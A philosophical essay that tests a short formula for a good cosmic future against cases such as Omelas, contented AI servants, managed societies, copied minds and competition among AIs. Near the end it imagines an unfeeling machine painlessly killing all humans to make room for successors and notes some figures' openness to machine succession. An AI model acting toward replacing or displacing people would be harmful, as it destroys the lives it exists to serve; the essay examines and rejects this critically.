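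If Fischer is right, the modest reading of "fun" also lets enjoyment go on indefinitely, because it includes repeatable pleasures such as strawberries and music. Discovery could be an occasional addition. A strict requirement of new insight would exclude most of these pleasures, and fun would end when the insights did. Williams could reply that a thousand years of excellent dinners would not make anyone want a thousand more. That may be true for many people if the food is the only attraction, but it is less convincing if they are eating with people they love.

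The formula doesn't require anyone to live forever. A civilisation can keep having fun for a billion years even if each of its members tires of life after a thousand, because old pleasures such as the Rubik's Cube are new to each child. Williams's argument, if it succeeds, is therefore much less of a problem for the future as a whole than for immortal individuals.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), which is about a world where technology has solved every practical problem, distinguishes the feeling of boredom from the question of whether a life is actually interesting. People who could redesign their brains could simply remove the feeling. Peer, a character in Greg Egan's *Permutation City*, does this, and his example shows why the solution doesn't satisfy everyone. Bostrom also observes that if interest means making profound discoveries, our most interesting years may already be behind us.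 A baby learns that objects continue to exist when she can't see them, and few adults ever learn anything so fundamental. Most of us don't conclude that adult life is worthless, so it may not matter much if people in utopia discover less than we do.

Bostrom takes the loss of purpose more seriously. In the interview with Clearer Thinking, he compares people today to insects, whose hard outer skeleton holds their soft parts together. Our skeleton is the things we have to do, such as earning the rent and brushing our teeth. He wonders whether we would turn into contented blobs if machines could do all of these things better than we can.

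His answer is to begin with pleasure and add to it. People could combine pleasure with a rich experience, such as contemplating beauty or understanding something true. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. Carrying a ball to 18 holes would be easy, so golfers make using a club part of the goal. In a world where an AI could achieve any result instantly, people could still set goals that count only if they achieve them themselves.

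This answers the worry that learning the slow way would be a pretence. A chess player knows that a computer could choose better moves, but she still enjoys working them out because she set out to win without its help. Artificial purposes do seem slight, though, if they are the only kind left. Unlike winning at golf, curing a disease matters whether or not the person who did it had chosen it as a goal.

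Bostrom thinks some of our more natural purposes would survive. If someone wants a friend to do something himself, and the friend cares about what she wants, he has a reason to do it, and no machine can do it for him. A guest who lets an AI write his wedding speech may disappoint the couple even if the speech is excellent. Traditions can give people purposes in the same way, since having robots perform a ritual would not continue the tradition. Bostrom also expects people to notice "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors or giving a beautiful shape to their lives, once urgent problems no longer distract them.

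Nearly all of the natural purposes on this list come from other people. Two friends can give each other something worth doing for as long as each cares who does it, even if there is no mathematics left to discover. If the members of a civilisation were indifferent to one another, these purposes would disappear, and they would be left with pleasure, contemplation and games such as golf.

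## What "care about each other" requires

In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), the American philosopher Stephen Darwall describes caring for a person as wanting what is good for her, for her own sake. Somebody can trade with a neighbour, enjoy her company and do whatever she asks without caring about her.

The last few words matter because people can want somebody's good for reasons that have nothing to do with her. Darwall takes an example from John Stuart Mill, who observed that people come to want money even when it is no use to them, because they associate it with other things they want. Similarly, a doctor could come to want her patients' recovery the way a collector wants a complete set of stamps. If a patient died, she would be frustrated, whereas someone who cared about him would be sad on his behalf.

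Caring about someone takes more than cooperating with them or enjoying their company. Two merchants who keep their bargains because each profits are cooperating, but either would leave for a cheaper supplier. A man may love a colleague's jokes and never think of visiting her in hospital. Obedience is even further from care. A soldier can obey an officer he despises, and a good friend may refuse to hand over the car keys to someone who has been drinking.

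Darwall also uses care to explain welfare. On his theory, what is good for a person is whatever it makes sense to want for her insofar as we care about her. This would be circular if caring meant wanting what is good for her. He avoids the circle by leaving care undefined and treating it as a psychological state that we can recognise from what it explains, such as one person's fear or joy for another. That works well enough for human beings, whose emotions we know. With stranger minds we would have to rely more on behaviour, such as whether one being notices how another is doing and makes sacrifices for the other without getting anything in return.

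The clause excludes some futures that meet the formula's other two conditions. Suppose that the members of a civilisation each live alone with an endless supply of puzzles and never give anybody else a thought. They may have plenty of fun, but they don't care about each other. (A universe containing a single mind would fail too, because there is nobody else to care about.)

Suppose that a society's favourite sport is humiliating each other. Everyone wins often enough to enjoy life, and the losers enjoy planning their revenge. Because even the victims have fun, only the requirement to care about each other excludes this society.

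### How humans came to have sympathy

Sympathy came first on the list of three human qualities that Yudkowsky drew up in 2009. He explained where he thought it came from in *Sympathetic Minds*, published the same year. The essay begins with mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform the same action. Yudkowsky thinks humans predict one another in a similar way. Another person's brain is too complicated to work out from scratch, so we put our own brain into a similar state and see what it does. He calls this empathy. Sympathy goes further, in that a sympathetic person smiles when someone else smiles and hurts when someone else hurts.

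Natural selection could have favoured this first in families. A mother who winces when her child winces will help the child in many kinds of situation, without a separate instinct for each. The same feeling was then useful between allies who traded favours, since the most formidable human is often the one with the most friends. Vampire bats share blood with other members of their colony, but a general urge to make one's friends happy earns more favours than an urge to bring them food. Evolution could in principle have given us an abstract desire for our relatives to get what they want. Yudkowsky thinks we evolved to share their feelings instead because our ancestors' brains could already imitate other minds, so this required a smaller change.

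Neuroscientists still disagree about how much mirror neurons explain, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that humans understand each other partly by imagining themselves in the other's place. A computer doesn't need to do this, because it can model a person separately and keep the feelings it models apart from its own goals. A machine whose goal was to get paperclips, and which was too weak to take them by force, would learn which actions made humans friendly and perform them, which might include smiling.

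Yudkowsky and Darwall mean slightly different things by sympathy. Darwall says we empathise with a severely depressed woman when we imagine how the world looks to her and feel how worthless she seems to herself. We sympathise with her when we see her as someone who cares about her would, and to that person she matters a great deal. Darwall's sense fits "care about each other" better, because a friend can share a gambler's excitement all the way to bankruptcy without doing him any good.

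Yudkowsky sees human sympathy as a product of our particular history, though he allows that a significant fraction of intelligent species that evolved elsewhere might have it too. Those without it might still trade with us and keep treaties for fear of reprisals, but they would never be friends with us or with each other. One participant in the discussion under *Sympathetic Minds* thought such aliens might develop an ethical code based on self-interest or clan honour, since they would need something to hold their society together. Someone replied, agreeing that they might have an instinct for keeping promises but saying they still wouldn't like each other. Their civilisation could be peaceful, rich and even fun, and fail the formula only because its members didn't care about each other.

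### Whether competition produces care

If Yudkowsky is right, care will be rare among minds that humans build or meet, so requiring it excludes a great deal. In a talk published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that care may be much less accidental. He was responding to the fear, also found in Bostrom's scenarios, that fierce competition among many AIs would eliminate everything except the drive to acquire resources and reproduce.

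Millidge pointed out that human values came out of fierce competition. Affection helps animals survive because friends help each other in trouble. Play and curiosity make them explore. Anger makes them punish cheats, and envy discourages any one of them from becoming powerful enough to ignore the rest. Many other mammals have something like these drives, so he suggested that a world of many competing AIs might develop similar ones.

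This depends on conditions he listed. The agents must have roughly equal power, because one that can defeat all the others together doesn't need allies. They must be able to gain by working together, communicate, and remember who cheated them. Cheating must also be possible, since many human values exist to prevent it. Finally, they must be unable to calculate the best move in every situation, so that they have to rely on general rules such as "do not steal".

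The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation, shows why memory matters. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the players meet again after each round with probability *p*, and the first player cooperates until the second cheats, then never cooperates again. The second player can expect 3/(1 − *p*) points by always cooperating, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*) by always cheating. Always cooperating earns more points when *p* is greater than 1/2.

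A selfish player therefore cooperates when she expects to meet her partner again and cheats when she knows this is the last round. Suppose instead that she values each point her partner gets at a fraction *c* of a point of her own. In the last round, cooperating with a cooperative partner is worth 3 + 3*c* to her and cheating is worth 5, so she cooperates if *c* is greater than 2/3. A player who cares this much behaves like a selfish one while cooperation benefits them both, and differs by continuing to cooperate when cheating would get her more points. However, *c* measures only part of what Darwall means by care.

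Competition can easily explain the behaviour they share. Readers who discussed the talk on LessWrong, under *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, mainly debated whether it also produces a high *c*. One commenter distinguished between valuing friendship for its own sake and acting like a friend because it is useful. People who do the latter may act out of habit, without working out the advantage each time, but such habits disappear quickly when they stop working. As a child, the commenter had a rule of asking his parents for lifts, and he dropped it almost as soon as it stopped serving him well. Partners who cooperate out of habit would likewise betray each other when it became advantageous, only a little later than partners who calculate, because the idea would take longer to occur to them.

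The same commenter compared Millidge's argument to Schmidhuber's belief that an AI rewarded for compressing data would make art. Friendship may be the best strategy available to apes, but an AI that acquires more computer chips can fill them with copies of itself, which are already on its side. Millidge raised a related possibility in the talk, that AIs might merge instead of trading.

Another commenter accepted that machines could develop trust, reputation and coalitions, but doubted that anyone should be glad about it. The commenter compared them to firms, which already have identities and reputations and make agreements with each other. This is useful to people, but nobody values a firm for its own sake, and a world containing only firms would be dead.

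The example is persuasive partly because firms are not conscious, so their world would fail the formula even without the requirement to care. Suppose instead that the firms were conscious and enjoyed doing business, but kept their contracts only while it was profitable and felt nothing when an old partner went bankrupt. Only the requirement to care would exclude this world.

Someone defending the talk replied that competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but conceded that it does not always do so. They added that cooperation might be a common outcome, but that it need not include humans or involve values we would think good. Someone else observed that humans mostly developed cooperation with others of similar power, and that our treatment of other animals is not encouraging.

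Yudkowsky and Millidge agree more than this dispute suggests. Both trace affection at least partly to the advantages of having allies, and both doubt that a mind able to calculate its advantage exactly would need affection. Millidge described a future in which AIs maintain something like a civilisation through "endless calculation of when is the optimal time to defect", possibly without ever defecting. Human history shows that competition can produce care in creatures with limited brains and similar strength. It gives much less reason to expect care from minds that can copy, merge with or read each other, so a criterion for a good future has to include care explicitly.

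### Six beings and the meaning of "each other"

Competition also shapes whom people care about. In Millidge's account, cooperation spreads because a group is stronger than the individuals it fights. Yudkowsky tentatively believes that human sympathy is on by default, but he notes that people switch it off for enemies. One commenter on *Sympathetic Minds* added that any definition of sympathy needs a rule for who receives it. In the formula, that rule is the phrase "each other", which is ambiguous.

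A world could contain six conscious beings in two groups of three. The members of each group are devoted friends, but the two groups hate each other and enjoy their long war. If the formula requires each being to care about *some* others, this world passes, because everyone has two friends. If each must care about *all* the others, it fails, because only 12 of the 30 possible relations of one being caring about another hold.

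Ordinary English allows both readings. "The people in this family care about each other" would be false if two sisters were enemies, but "The people in this city care about each other" can be true even if most have never met. The formula is about galaxies, so a reader would naturally choose the weaker reading, which permits the war.

The stronger reading excludes this war because the enemies don't care about each other at all. But mild care wouldn't prevent every war. Suppose A, B and C can carry out a raid that raises their welfare by 10 units each and lowers that of D, E and F by 12 units each. If the raiders value an enemy's welfare at a fraction *c* of their own, they compare a gain of 30 with a loss of 36*c*. They will attack unless *c* is at least 5/6, which means that universal care would have to be nearly as strong as self-interest to stop them.

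The stronger reading, that everyone cares deeply about everyone else, is very demanding. Thinking about each of eight billion people for one second would take more than 250 years. General goodwill takes less time, but few humans have ever cared about strangers nearly as much as they care about their children, so the stronger reading would rule out almost any future with recognisably human inhabitants. Meeting it might also damage the relationships it is meant to protect, because part of the value of having friends is that they care about us more than about everybody else.

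Darwall's distinction between care and respect suggests a solution. We care for someone as a being whose life can go well or badly, and we respect her as one who can make her own choices. He writes that we *demand* respect from others but *hope* for care, "from some at least". A civilisation could meet both expectations if everyone had some people who cared about them and everyone respected everyone else. In the six-being world, the 12 relations of care could stay, and the other 18 would have to become relations of respect. A, B and C would then leave D, E and F in peace whatever the value of *c*.

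This reading excludes the war and is much less demanding than universal love, but it adds something the formula does not mention. A person could also respect a starving stranger's rights and still let him starve, so respect works best with at least a little goodwill.

### Whether care matters apart from how it feels

A hedonist can welcome the clause without thinking that care has any value of its own. Affection is enjoyable, and people who care about each other prevent a lot of suffering. To find out whether it matters in any other way, we need cases where the experience and the care come apart. Hedonists and objective list theorists would judge four such cases differently:

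| Case | Hedonist | Objective list theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship with a convincing fake | As good as a real friendship if it feels the same and she never finds out | Pleasant, but not a friendship |
| Unreciprocated love | Good or bad for the lover depending on how it feels | The love may be worth something, but a great good is missing |
| Affection installed by a designer | No worse for having been installed | Good if it is a genuine response to the other person |
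| Care that overrides someone's wishes | Good if it leaves her happier overall | Better health or safety may not make up for lost autonomy |

In one of Darwall's examples, a novelist happily believes her book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Darwall thinks two people who care about her could agree on every other fact and still disagree about whether this belief is good for her. People could disagree in the same way about whether it is good for someone to befriend a program that feels nothing but always says what a loving friend would say.

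Hedonists can explain why most of us find the program disappointing. In ordinary life we tend to find out when friends are fake, usually when we most need them, so we have learned to dread fake friends. This is plausible, but it doesn't account for what we want for other people. Darwall wants his children's lives both to seem valuable to them and to be valuable, and he thinks that the two together contribute far more than either alone. A father who learned that his daughter's only friend was an empty program would probably be sad for her even if he was certain that she would never find out.

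A hedonist planner would still have one reason to prefer real friends. Two people who enjoy each other's company are as happy as two people with a fake friend each, and the fake friends use up matter and energy. But this reason holds only until the planner finds a source of pleasure that uses fewer resources than friendship. A future in which everyone has only a fake friend does not meet the formula, because its inhabitants do not care about each other, even if they are fond of their programs.

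Unreciprocated love is harder to classify under the formula. Suppose that, of the six beings, A loves B, B loves C, and so on round to F, who loves A. Every being cares about someone and is cared about by someone, but no two care about each other. If "each other" requires mutual care between pairs, this future fails the criterion.

Strictly requiring care to be mutual would go too far, though. A newborn does not want its mother's good for her sake, yet Darwall notes that parents often count raising children among the most satisfying experiences of their lives. He attributes this partly to their appreciation of each child's worth. On this view, loving someone can be good for the person who loves, even before she gets anything in return. The sensible requirement is that most people have some mutual relationships alongside any one-sided ones.

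Affection isn't fake just because a designer installed it. Nobody chooses to love her newborn child, and if Yudkowsky's account is right, natural selection installed that love for reasons that had nothing to do with anyone's happiness. The LessWrong commenter who distinguished friendship from useful habits went further and counted only the kind that evolution gave us as real.

What the affection responds to matters more. Human love usually depends, at least a little, on what the other person is like and how she behaves. A designer could make a mind that adored whoever held a certain password and went on adoring him while he tortured it. Hedonists would object only to the torture. List theorists could add that this mind isn't anybody's friend, because its devotion has nothing to do with the person who receives it. The mind may not meet Darwall's definition of care either, unless it wants what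 is good for its torturer and not just to please him. Beings made to enjoy serving others also raise the question of whether somebody is exploiting them.

Care that overrides a person's wishes is the most serious of these problems for the formula, because it can be genuine. In Darwall's example, a loving parent may treat a toddler's refusal to eat broccoli only as evidence about what is good for him, such as how miserable eating it would make him. Once he has grown up, his refusal counts in its own right. A parent who still considers only what is good for him is being paternalistic, but has not stopped caring about him. Care, as Darwall defines it, is concerned with how someone's life goes, and the person living that life may be wrong about what is good for them.

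A civilisation of affectionate guardians and contented wards could meet these criteria for a billion years. The guardians would choose the wards' friends, work and opinions, and would often choose well. A hedonist should approve if the wards are happier this way. List theorists who value autonomy would weigh its loss against whatever the wards gain. Some interference is clearly justified, such as pulling a distracted friend out of the path of a bus. *Autonomy and intervention* (1995), a book about paternalism in caring relationships, treats autonomy as a basic good but not the only one, and allows people to intervene to prevent grave harm or provide important benefits.

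Requiring respect as well as care would exclude the permanent guardians, just as it excluded the war between the two groups of three. It would probably exclude few good futures. Respect in Darwall's sense is a response to the capacity for free choice, so playful creatures without that capacity could still meet the requirement by caring for each other. The guardians would most likely argue that their wards lack the capacity. That might be true after a few thousand years in which nobody let the wards decide anything, so the requirement also has to cover how they came to lack it.

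## Bad futures that satisfy the formula

The formula requires conscious beings who are having fun, but doesn't specify how many of them must be. Suppose a future society has 100 billion people, and 99 percent of them have close friends and wonderful lives. The other 1 percent, a billion people, or about an eighth of the number alive today, live in torment. Whether this society satisfies the formula depends on whether some, most or all of its members must be having fun.

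### Some, most or all

| Future | Some | Most | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two friends have fun while 100 billion people suffer | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 99 percent flourish and 1 percent live in torment | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone flourishes except one person with lasting depression | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Hardly anyone would defend the first reading, and the second allows a billion people to be in torment. The third is far too strict for a large population. Suppose each person independently has a 1 in a billion chance of a miserable life. In a population of 100 billion, about 100 people will be miserable, and the chance that nobody is miserable is about 1 in 10⁴³. A village of 100 people, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of misery, would satisfy the third reading about 90 percent of the time, although its members are a million times more likely to be miserable. The third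 reading therefore rules out nearly every large civilisation, however well its members look after one another.

Requiring everyone to have fun all the time conflicts with requiring them to care about each other, because caring people grieve when a friend dies. A sensible version of the fun criterion would require people to enjoy their lives as a whole, and would allow for bad luck.

In *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, the American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin (1973) describes a joyful city by the sea with no king, slaves or soldiers. The city keeps a child of nearly ten locked in a basement room about three paces long and two wide, where it sits in its own excrement and lives on half a bowl of corn meal and grease a day. Everyone in the city knows that the child is there, that their harvests, their children's health and "the tenderness of their friendships" depend on its misery, and that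 a single kind word to it would end these benefits.

If Omelas has 10,000 people, only 0.01 percent of them are suffering, a hundredth of the share in the society of 100 billion. Yet many readers find Omelas at least as disturbing, because the others are happy *by means of* the child's misery. A numerical threshold can't capture that, and neither can the requirement to care, at least on its weaker readings, because the young people who visit the child go home in tears or in a rage and would like to help. Over the years they persuade themselves that the child is too damaged to enjoy its freedom, though it still sometimes begs to be let out.

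Le Guin took the idea from Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* and an 1891 address by the philosopher William James, as Fenton-Hathaway (2017) notes. Some readers side with the people who stay. Paul Firenze defends their character without appealing to the greatest happiness of the greatest number, in an essay subtitled *An Ethical Defense of the Ones Who Remain in Omelas*. But even if the residents are decent people, it doesn't follow that anyone should want a future like theirs.

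### Why fun might not outweigh torment

Suffering-focused writers give priority to preventing suffering, and many of them reject any reading of the formula on which enough fun makes up for torment. In *On purported positive goods "outweighing" suffering*, Vinding (2020) complains that people who defend such outweighing seldom explain what it means. A woman who endures a painful operation so that she can walk again benefits from what she went through, whereas the child in Omelas suffers and gets nothing in return.

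In one of Vinding's test cases, a victim is tortured in the Colosseum to entertain a crowd. Suppose the torture is as bad as a million spectators' enjoyment is good. If pleasure and pain add up, the show is worthwhile once the crowd is larger than a million. A different ratio of pain to pleasure would only change how large the crowd must be.

The writers Vinding discusses block this result in different ways. Richard Ryder allows pleasure to outweigh pain within one life but never between two. Clark Wolf accepts that happiness is good in itself but denies that it can cancel suffering. Schopenhauer went further, holding that even his own present wellbeing could not undo his earlier suffering. Others see ethics as solving problems, and argue that agony has a victim while failing to create happiness that no existing person wants does not.

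Critics reply with a case in which refusing the trade seems absurd. In a population that is neither happy nor suffering, one person could endure something mildly and briefly unpleasant so that everyone else would live in bliss. Vinding answers that the critics describe these people as "muddling on", which makes them sound troubled, and that the case for hurting one of them would be weaker if they were perfectly untroubled to begin with. That is fair, but most people would probably still accept one person having a brief headache if it meant billions of others would live in bliss.

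Another objection is that it seems wrong to destroy a paradise, even painlessly, to prevent one mild pain. Vinding points out that destroying it would involve other wrongs, such as premature deaths, and suggests asking instead whether it would be right to create a new paradise if that required making one being suffer. Whoever founded Omelas faced this choice, and it is much less obvious that they should have gone ahead.

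Both objections use mild pain, so they don't rule out the view that only extreme suffering is beyond compensation. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has examined a view of this type, which holds that no amount of happiness can counterbalance other people's lives if those lives are bad enough. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper explains that the threshold could be so extreme that we can't be sure anyone will ever live a life that bad. Someone with a lower threshold need not favor human extinction either, because ranking one population above another does not by itself determine what people should do.

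A workable fix is to distinguish people who have bad luck from people whom others abandon. Nearly everyone (far more than 99 percent) should enjoy their life as a whole, and people should never leave anyone in torment they know about and could end. This rules out Omelas, whatever its size, and the society with a billion people in torment, but allows the civilisation in which 100 people out of 100 billion have terrible luck. An exception for people who refuse help would let an ascetic choose to suffer.

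The repair leaves the formula almost as general, since it rules out no kind of body, mind or culture. Some people will still think it excludes good futures. For example, a strict utilitarian who would accept Omelas on one planet should also welcome a galaxy of such cities. Suffering-focused writers may think the repair too lax, because it would still allow 100 people to be in torment. On some views, even tiny amounts of suffering would remove most of a future's value.

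### Servants who love their work

In Kazuo Ishiguro's 2021 novel *Klara and the Sun*, Klara is a robot companion with roughly human intelligence and feelings. Her makers designed her to want nothing more than the good of the child she serves, a disabled girl named Josie. At the end of the book, Klara stands in a junkyard, perfectly content, remembering her years of service. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel (2025) grants that Klara's existence makes several people happy and nobody unhappy, but he still thinks nobody should build beings like her.

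A civilisation with a million owners and a billion Klaras could satisfy the whole formula. The Klaras are conscious, enjoy themselves, and love their owners, who may well love them back.

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) sets aside the usual objections to slavery by imagining AI servants who enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral and could leave at any time. They have wanted to serve since they were created, so nobody has overwritten their earlier wishes. However, all their desires relate to serving. Bales argues that creating such beings impairs their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves.

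Part of Bales's argument is that all of a servant's aims derive from somebody else's. It wants to vacuum because some human wants a clean room, and it wants to drive because some human wants to be somewhere else. Bales compares the servant to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he likes and never puts her own wishes first. Many people think she lacks self-respect, and she presumably still has some desires of her own, while the servant has none.

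The rest of the argument concerns where the desires come from. In an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working graduate student and Beth is a relaxed one. Their dean hypnotises Beth into having the same desires as Ann, but only Ann's desires seem to be her own. Physics, genes and parents shape everybody's desires, so an outside cause alone can't make a desire illegitimate. Bales thinks the problem arises when one agent shapes another's desires without respecting her as an agent, for example by making her a tool for satisfying the first agent's wishes.

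In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), his main opponent, the philosopher Steve Petersen, imagines a robot that enjoys the smell of clean laundry as intensely as humans enjoy an orgasm. That seems arbitrary to us, but our fondness for tea would seem just as arbitrary to the robot. Retrievers love to fetch because people bred them that way, and nobody thinks it cruel to throw a stick for them. Petersen adds that servants could have more impressive passions, such as proving theorems. He agrees that nobody may own such robots, or force them to keep doing laundry if they come to reject it.

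Petersen's best argument is that designing a robot from scratch to love laundry leaves no one worse off. If an engineer takes someone who would have been a philosopher and turns her into a happy launderer, she has lost something, but the robot would otherwise not exist. It is hard to believe that adding one more contented being makes the world worse. We don't think the birth of a dolphin makes the world worse, even though dolphins can't read philosophy.

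Bales replies that an act can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. He borrows an example from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery. The child may be glad to exist, but the couple have still done something terrible. This shows that Petersen's test is incomplete, but not that creating a joyful servant is similarly terrible, since a human slave normally has wishes that slavery frustrates.

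Petersen's argument is weaker when we compare whole futures, because a civilisation has limited matter and energy. If it uses them to run a billion Klaras, it can't use them to run a billion beings with projects of their own. Petersen says that a consequentialist who has to choose between two possible people should create the one with the better life. Unless a life of service is as good as any other, a future made up mostly of servants looks like a poor use of resources, even if each servant is a welcome addition.

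The formula can be repaired by adding a rule that nobody should create a being who wants only what serves someone else. The rule still allows most lives of service. A devoted nurse has other interests, and Bales notes that even labradors have many desires unrelated to humans. He would also object to AIs built solely to promote the good, which he calls hammers in the hands of morality. Extending the rule to those AIs would exclude a civilisation of tireless altruists, which may be too restrictive.

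The repair does exclude the case that most worries Schwitzgebel and Garza in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, which is a human-grade AI whose makers give it a desire to sacrifice itself cheerfully for them. The practical drawback is that a civilisation has to accept that the people it creates may refuse to do what it wants. Schwitzgebel argues that a person with proper self-respect will sometimes refuse other people's goals, and will be ready to rebel if they oppress her badly enough.

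### A contented society under management

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the state shows flowers to babies from a servant caste, the Deltas, and then gives them electric shocks so that they will grow up hating nature and won't waste time on it. It conditions the upper castes too, and keeps everyone cheerful with a drug called soma. It also discourages lasting attachments, so this society would probably fail the requirement that people care about each other.

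One test of the formula is a future in which people may have lifelong friends and nobody is anyone else's servant, but officials decide which sciences, books and kinds of love will exist. The officials design each generation to be happy with the selection. People have fun and learn new things within the permitted range. They have no complaints, because they have never heard of the things left out, such as music.

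A society could end up like this without a tyrant. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a broadly liberal civilisation might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural or threaten public order, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. They also suggest people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, until they were highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances".

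Adding a right to leave would not solve the problem. Bales's servants can leave whenever they like but never want to, and people can walk out of Omelas, but the child stays in the basement. It would be better to require that people know other ways of living exist and are able to want and adopt them.

This repair rules out more than a ban on abandoning people to torment would. It might exclude a happy religious community that tells its children little about the outside world, or a peaceful species with no curiosity about how others live. It must also tolerate some shaping of desires, since every parent encourages some and discourages others. Bales suspects that creators can choose a being's goals without impairing its autonomy if they have its flourishing in mind and leave it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue it. That standard usually allows parents to make a child practise the piano,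 but it does not allow officials to breed a taste for obedience.

The managed society is also much less bad than Omelas. Its inhabitants miss out on a great deal, but none of them needs rescuing. A hedonist may see nothing wrong with it as long as the permitted pleasures are as good as the forbidden ones.

### A galaxy of copies

Suppose six friends who live as software have a delightful year together, full of jokes, quarrels and discoveries. Somebody then runs the same program on a trillion computers in sync. Every copy of every friend is conscious, cares about five others and has fun. None of them gets bored, because each lives through the year only once. The account of fun in terms of novelty doesn't rule out this future, because it excludes repetition within a life but not between lives.

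Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a future of almost wholly identical lives as one that could lose nearly all its value if diversity matters. It is less clear whether this future should count as bad. If a second copy of a life added nothing because the same experiences had already happened, then running a second copy of a person being tortured would also add nothing, yet most people would try to prevent it. If duplicate suffering counts, duplicate joy probably does too. This future would then contain a great deal of good, and would be a great waste only compared with one with varied lives.

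To fix this, the formula could require people's lives to differ in ways they care about. Without the words "they care about", changing one pixel in each copy would be enough. But those words also make the requirement hard to apply, since somebody has to decide how much difference is enough. Suppose the trillion computers run 100 billion different groups of six friends, with ten copies of each. The galaxy then contains more different people than have ever lived on Earth, yet nine out of ten groups are duplicates.

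Whether to add this clause depends on how people use the formula. If they use it to filter the futures that history might produce, the clause is hardly needed, because people who choose their own lives are unlikely to end up identical. The clause matters much more if a powerful agent adopts the formula as a target. Once the agent has designed one group that satisfies the formula, copying that group is the easiest way to make more, for the same reason that an agent maximising pleasure would fill space with hedonium.

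### Joyful successors

The last bad future can be perfect at the time we judge it and still be bad because of how it came about. An unfeeling machine kills every human painlessly in a single night, then creates new beings. A million years from now, their descendants fill the galaxy, and they are varied, free, affectionate and having a wonderful time.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the book that introduced the experience machine, Nozick distinguished two ways of judging how a society divides its goods. End-state principles are based only on who has what at a given time, while historical principles are also based on how people came to have it. In Nozick's example, we can't judge whether it is just for prisoners to have so little from their current conditions alone, because it also depends on whether they committed the crimes they are imprisoned for.

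The same distinction applies to futures. Suppose one galaxy came about through murder and another through the free choices of everyone involved, and the two are now exactly alike. Under any criterion that depends only on the present state, both galaxies pass or both fail. Adding more conditions on the present state won't help, because each condition will be true of both galaxies or of neither.

A defender of the formula could apply it to the whole future, starting today, instead of to its final state. That would exclude many massacres, since people who slaughter their neighbours don't care about them, but it would not exclude this one. The humans cared about each other and had fun until the night they died, their successors did the same afterwards, and the machine was never conscious.

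Richard Sutton and Larry Page both seemed willing to see machines succeed humanity. In their remarks reported in *If Anyone Builds It*, neither required the successors to be happy or kind. The three-part formula is stricter, but a future that begins with the massacre of humanity still satisfies it if the successors are conscious, care about each other and have fun.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer on the same page that wiping out humanity would be "a grotesque tragedy in its own right", and they compare killing everyone who stands in the way to what a supervillain would do. They also see no need to choose between protecting people alive today and securing a good long-term future, because they think holding off on superintelligence is the best way to do both.

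If they are right, nobody faces the dilemma in practice, but this doesn't settle what to say if somebody did. Suppose the killing deprives 8 billion people of 40 years of life each, or 320 billion years. If the successors number 100 billion at any time and last for a million years, they will enjoy 100,000 trillion years of life. The loss is about three millionths of the gain, so anyone who only adds and subtracts years of life will consider it negligible. To reject this future, one has to think that killing people to make room for others is wrong in a way that later happiness doesn't make up for.

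If a couple murdered their elderly neighbours and raised three delightful children in the empty house, many people would say that the children's happiness didn't make the murder acceptable, but they wouldn't hold the murder against the children. The historical repair should work in the same way. It restricts which futures people may bring about, without implying that the successors' lives are worth less or that somebody should end them.

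A repair that required an innocent history would rule out every future, because almost every country has killing in its past. Requiring innocence only from now on would still reject a million wonderful years because of one war in the next century. The narrower requirement that nobody kills or drives out existing people *to make room* for their successors avoids both problems.

This version is almost as general, because it rules out one way of reaching a future without ruling out the future itself. Humans could still choose to have fewer children or turn themselves into something else. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, for example, describes a peaceful transition to a world that AIs dominate, in which individual humans upload their minds or live well on the new wealth. Its case rests on the principle that we should not discriminate against sophisticated minds because of what they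 are made of, and someone can fully accept that principle while objecting to the massacre.

### The formula with every repair

With these repairs, and the requirement of respect from the discussion of care, the formula becomes:

> Conscious beings who care about each other and respect each other's choices are having fun. Nearly all of them enjoy their lives as a whole. If they know someone is in torment and they can end it, they do, unless that person refuses help. Nobody created any of them to want only what serves someone else. They can find out about other ways of living and adopt them, and their lives differ in ways they care about. Nobody killed or drove out earlier people to make room for them.

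The new version is about eight times as long as the old one, but it still doesn't mention human beings, planets, governments or population size. Five-eyed creatures and beings of light can satisfy it as easily as we can. Nearly all the additions concern how people treat one another, and they rule out few good futures because few good futures depend on treating people badly.

However, small losses add up across this section's five repairs, which concern torment, servitude, alternatives, variety and killing. If each repair wrongly rejected 2 percent of the good futures that passed the earlier ones, together they would reject about 10 percent. If each rejected 10 percent, together they would reject about 41 percent. The repairs concerning alternatives and variety are the most likely to reject 10 percent, and the bad futures that motivated them are the least terrible. Someone who wants only a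 filter could reasonably leave both out.

Another option is to keep the short formula as a statement of what to hope for and list the repairs separately as prohibitions. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, says people agree much more about what they don't want than about what they do. Everyone wants less illness and poverty, but people disagree about whether an ideal society would offer endless pleasure, hard work towards difficult goals, or thousands of small communities with nothing in common. Bostrom adds that it is hard to describe a utopia that even you yourself would find attractive. A world without childhood leukaemia is plainly better than ours, but after enough such improvements people no longer see the result as a life they would want. Vinding quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman making a similar point, that reducing suffering is a widely accepted aim for society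 while making people happier is a very controversial one.

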